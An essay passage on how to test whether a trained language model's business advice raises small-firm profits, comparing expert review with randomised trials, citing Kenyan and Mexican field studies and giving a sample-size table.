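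Good writing can sway experts as well as judge models. Experts may also guess which model wrote an answer, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, because models have recognisable styles. It would help to show the experts only the recommended action first, then the reasoning and the promised saving. A preference that appeared only in the second round would suggest that training had improved the presentation more than the choice of action.

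Experts can judge whether the advice makes sense given the accounts, but their review can't show whether it would raise profit, because they don't observe the result.

### A randomised trial

To measure the effect on profit, a firm would have to give the advice to randomly chosen businesses and compare them with the rest. Hidden causes of profit would then affect both groups equally on average, so nobody would need to record them. The trial's results would also reflect what owners do with the advice, which the audit leaves out.

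This turned out to be decisive in a trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, which Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, describe. Half could ask a business assistant based on GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp, and the others received ordinary business guides. The researchers found no clear average effect on an index of revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing well before the trial improved by about 15%, while the weaker ones did about 8% worse. (The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10%.)

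The weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and received similar advice. The weaker ones tended to pick generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more, while the stronger ones picked changes that suited them, such as finding another source of power during blackouts. An audit of the advice alone would have given both groups about the same score. Intuit's model gives one recommendation instead of several, so owners have less opportunity to choose poorly, but they can still ignore the advice or carry it out badly.

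Trials of human advice are expensive. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar, 2018) reports on a trial with 432 Mexican businesses, 150 of which received four hours of consulting a week for a year. At full price, the consulting cost $11,856 per business, or about $1.8 million for all 150. The effect on profit after one year was positive but depended on the method of analysis. Official employment records for the next five years provided stronger evidence, showing that the businesses that had received consulting had 57% more employees than those that had not.

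Advice from a language model costs far less to deliver, and Intuit's accounting software already records the results. The main difficulty is the number of businesses needed to detect a small effect. A common rule of thumb, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

businesses per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If the prediction errors that Harsola and colleagues found for gross profit are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.33. The table shows the results of applying the rule to the audit's estimates. The trained model's lift here means its gain over no advice.

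| Comparison | Difference | Businesses per group |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's advice or none, if every owner follows it | 0.0228 | 3,400 |
| The same, if half of the owners follow it | 0.0114 | 13,400 |
| Trained model or Claude Opus 4.6, if every owner follows the advice | 0.0124 | 11,300 |
| Trained model or untrained model, if every owner follows the advice | 0.0058 | 51,800 |

Confirming the gain from training would therefore take more than 100,000 businesses and at least a year, by which time a newer model would probably have replaced both versions. Real growth figures also have more extreme values than a bell curve, which would raise the number of businesses needed. A trial the size of the Kenyan one could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more. It could still reveal serious harm, and it would show how many owners follow the advice.

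A small trial could also test the audit. Intuit could pick a harmless action with an unusually large estimated effect in the audit, and suggest it to half of a random sample of businesses. If that estimate were 10 percentage points and every owner followed the suggestion, about 175 businesses per group would be enough to check it.
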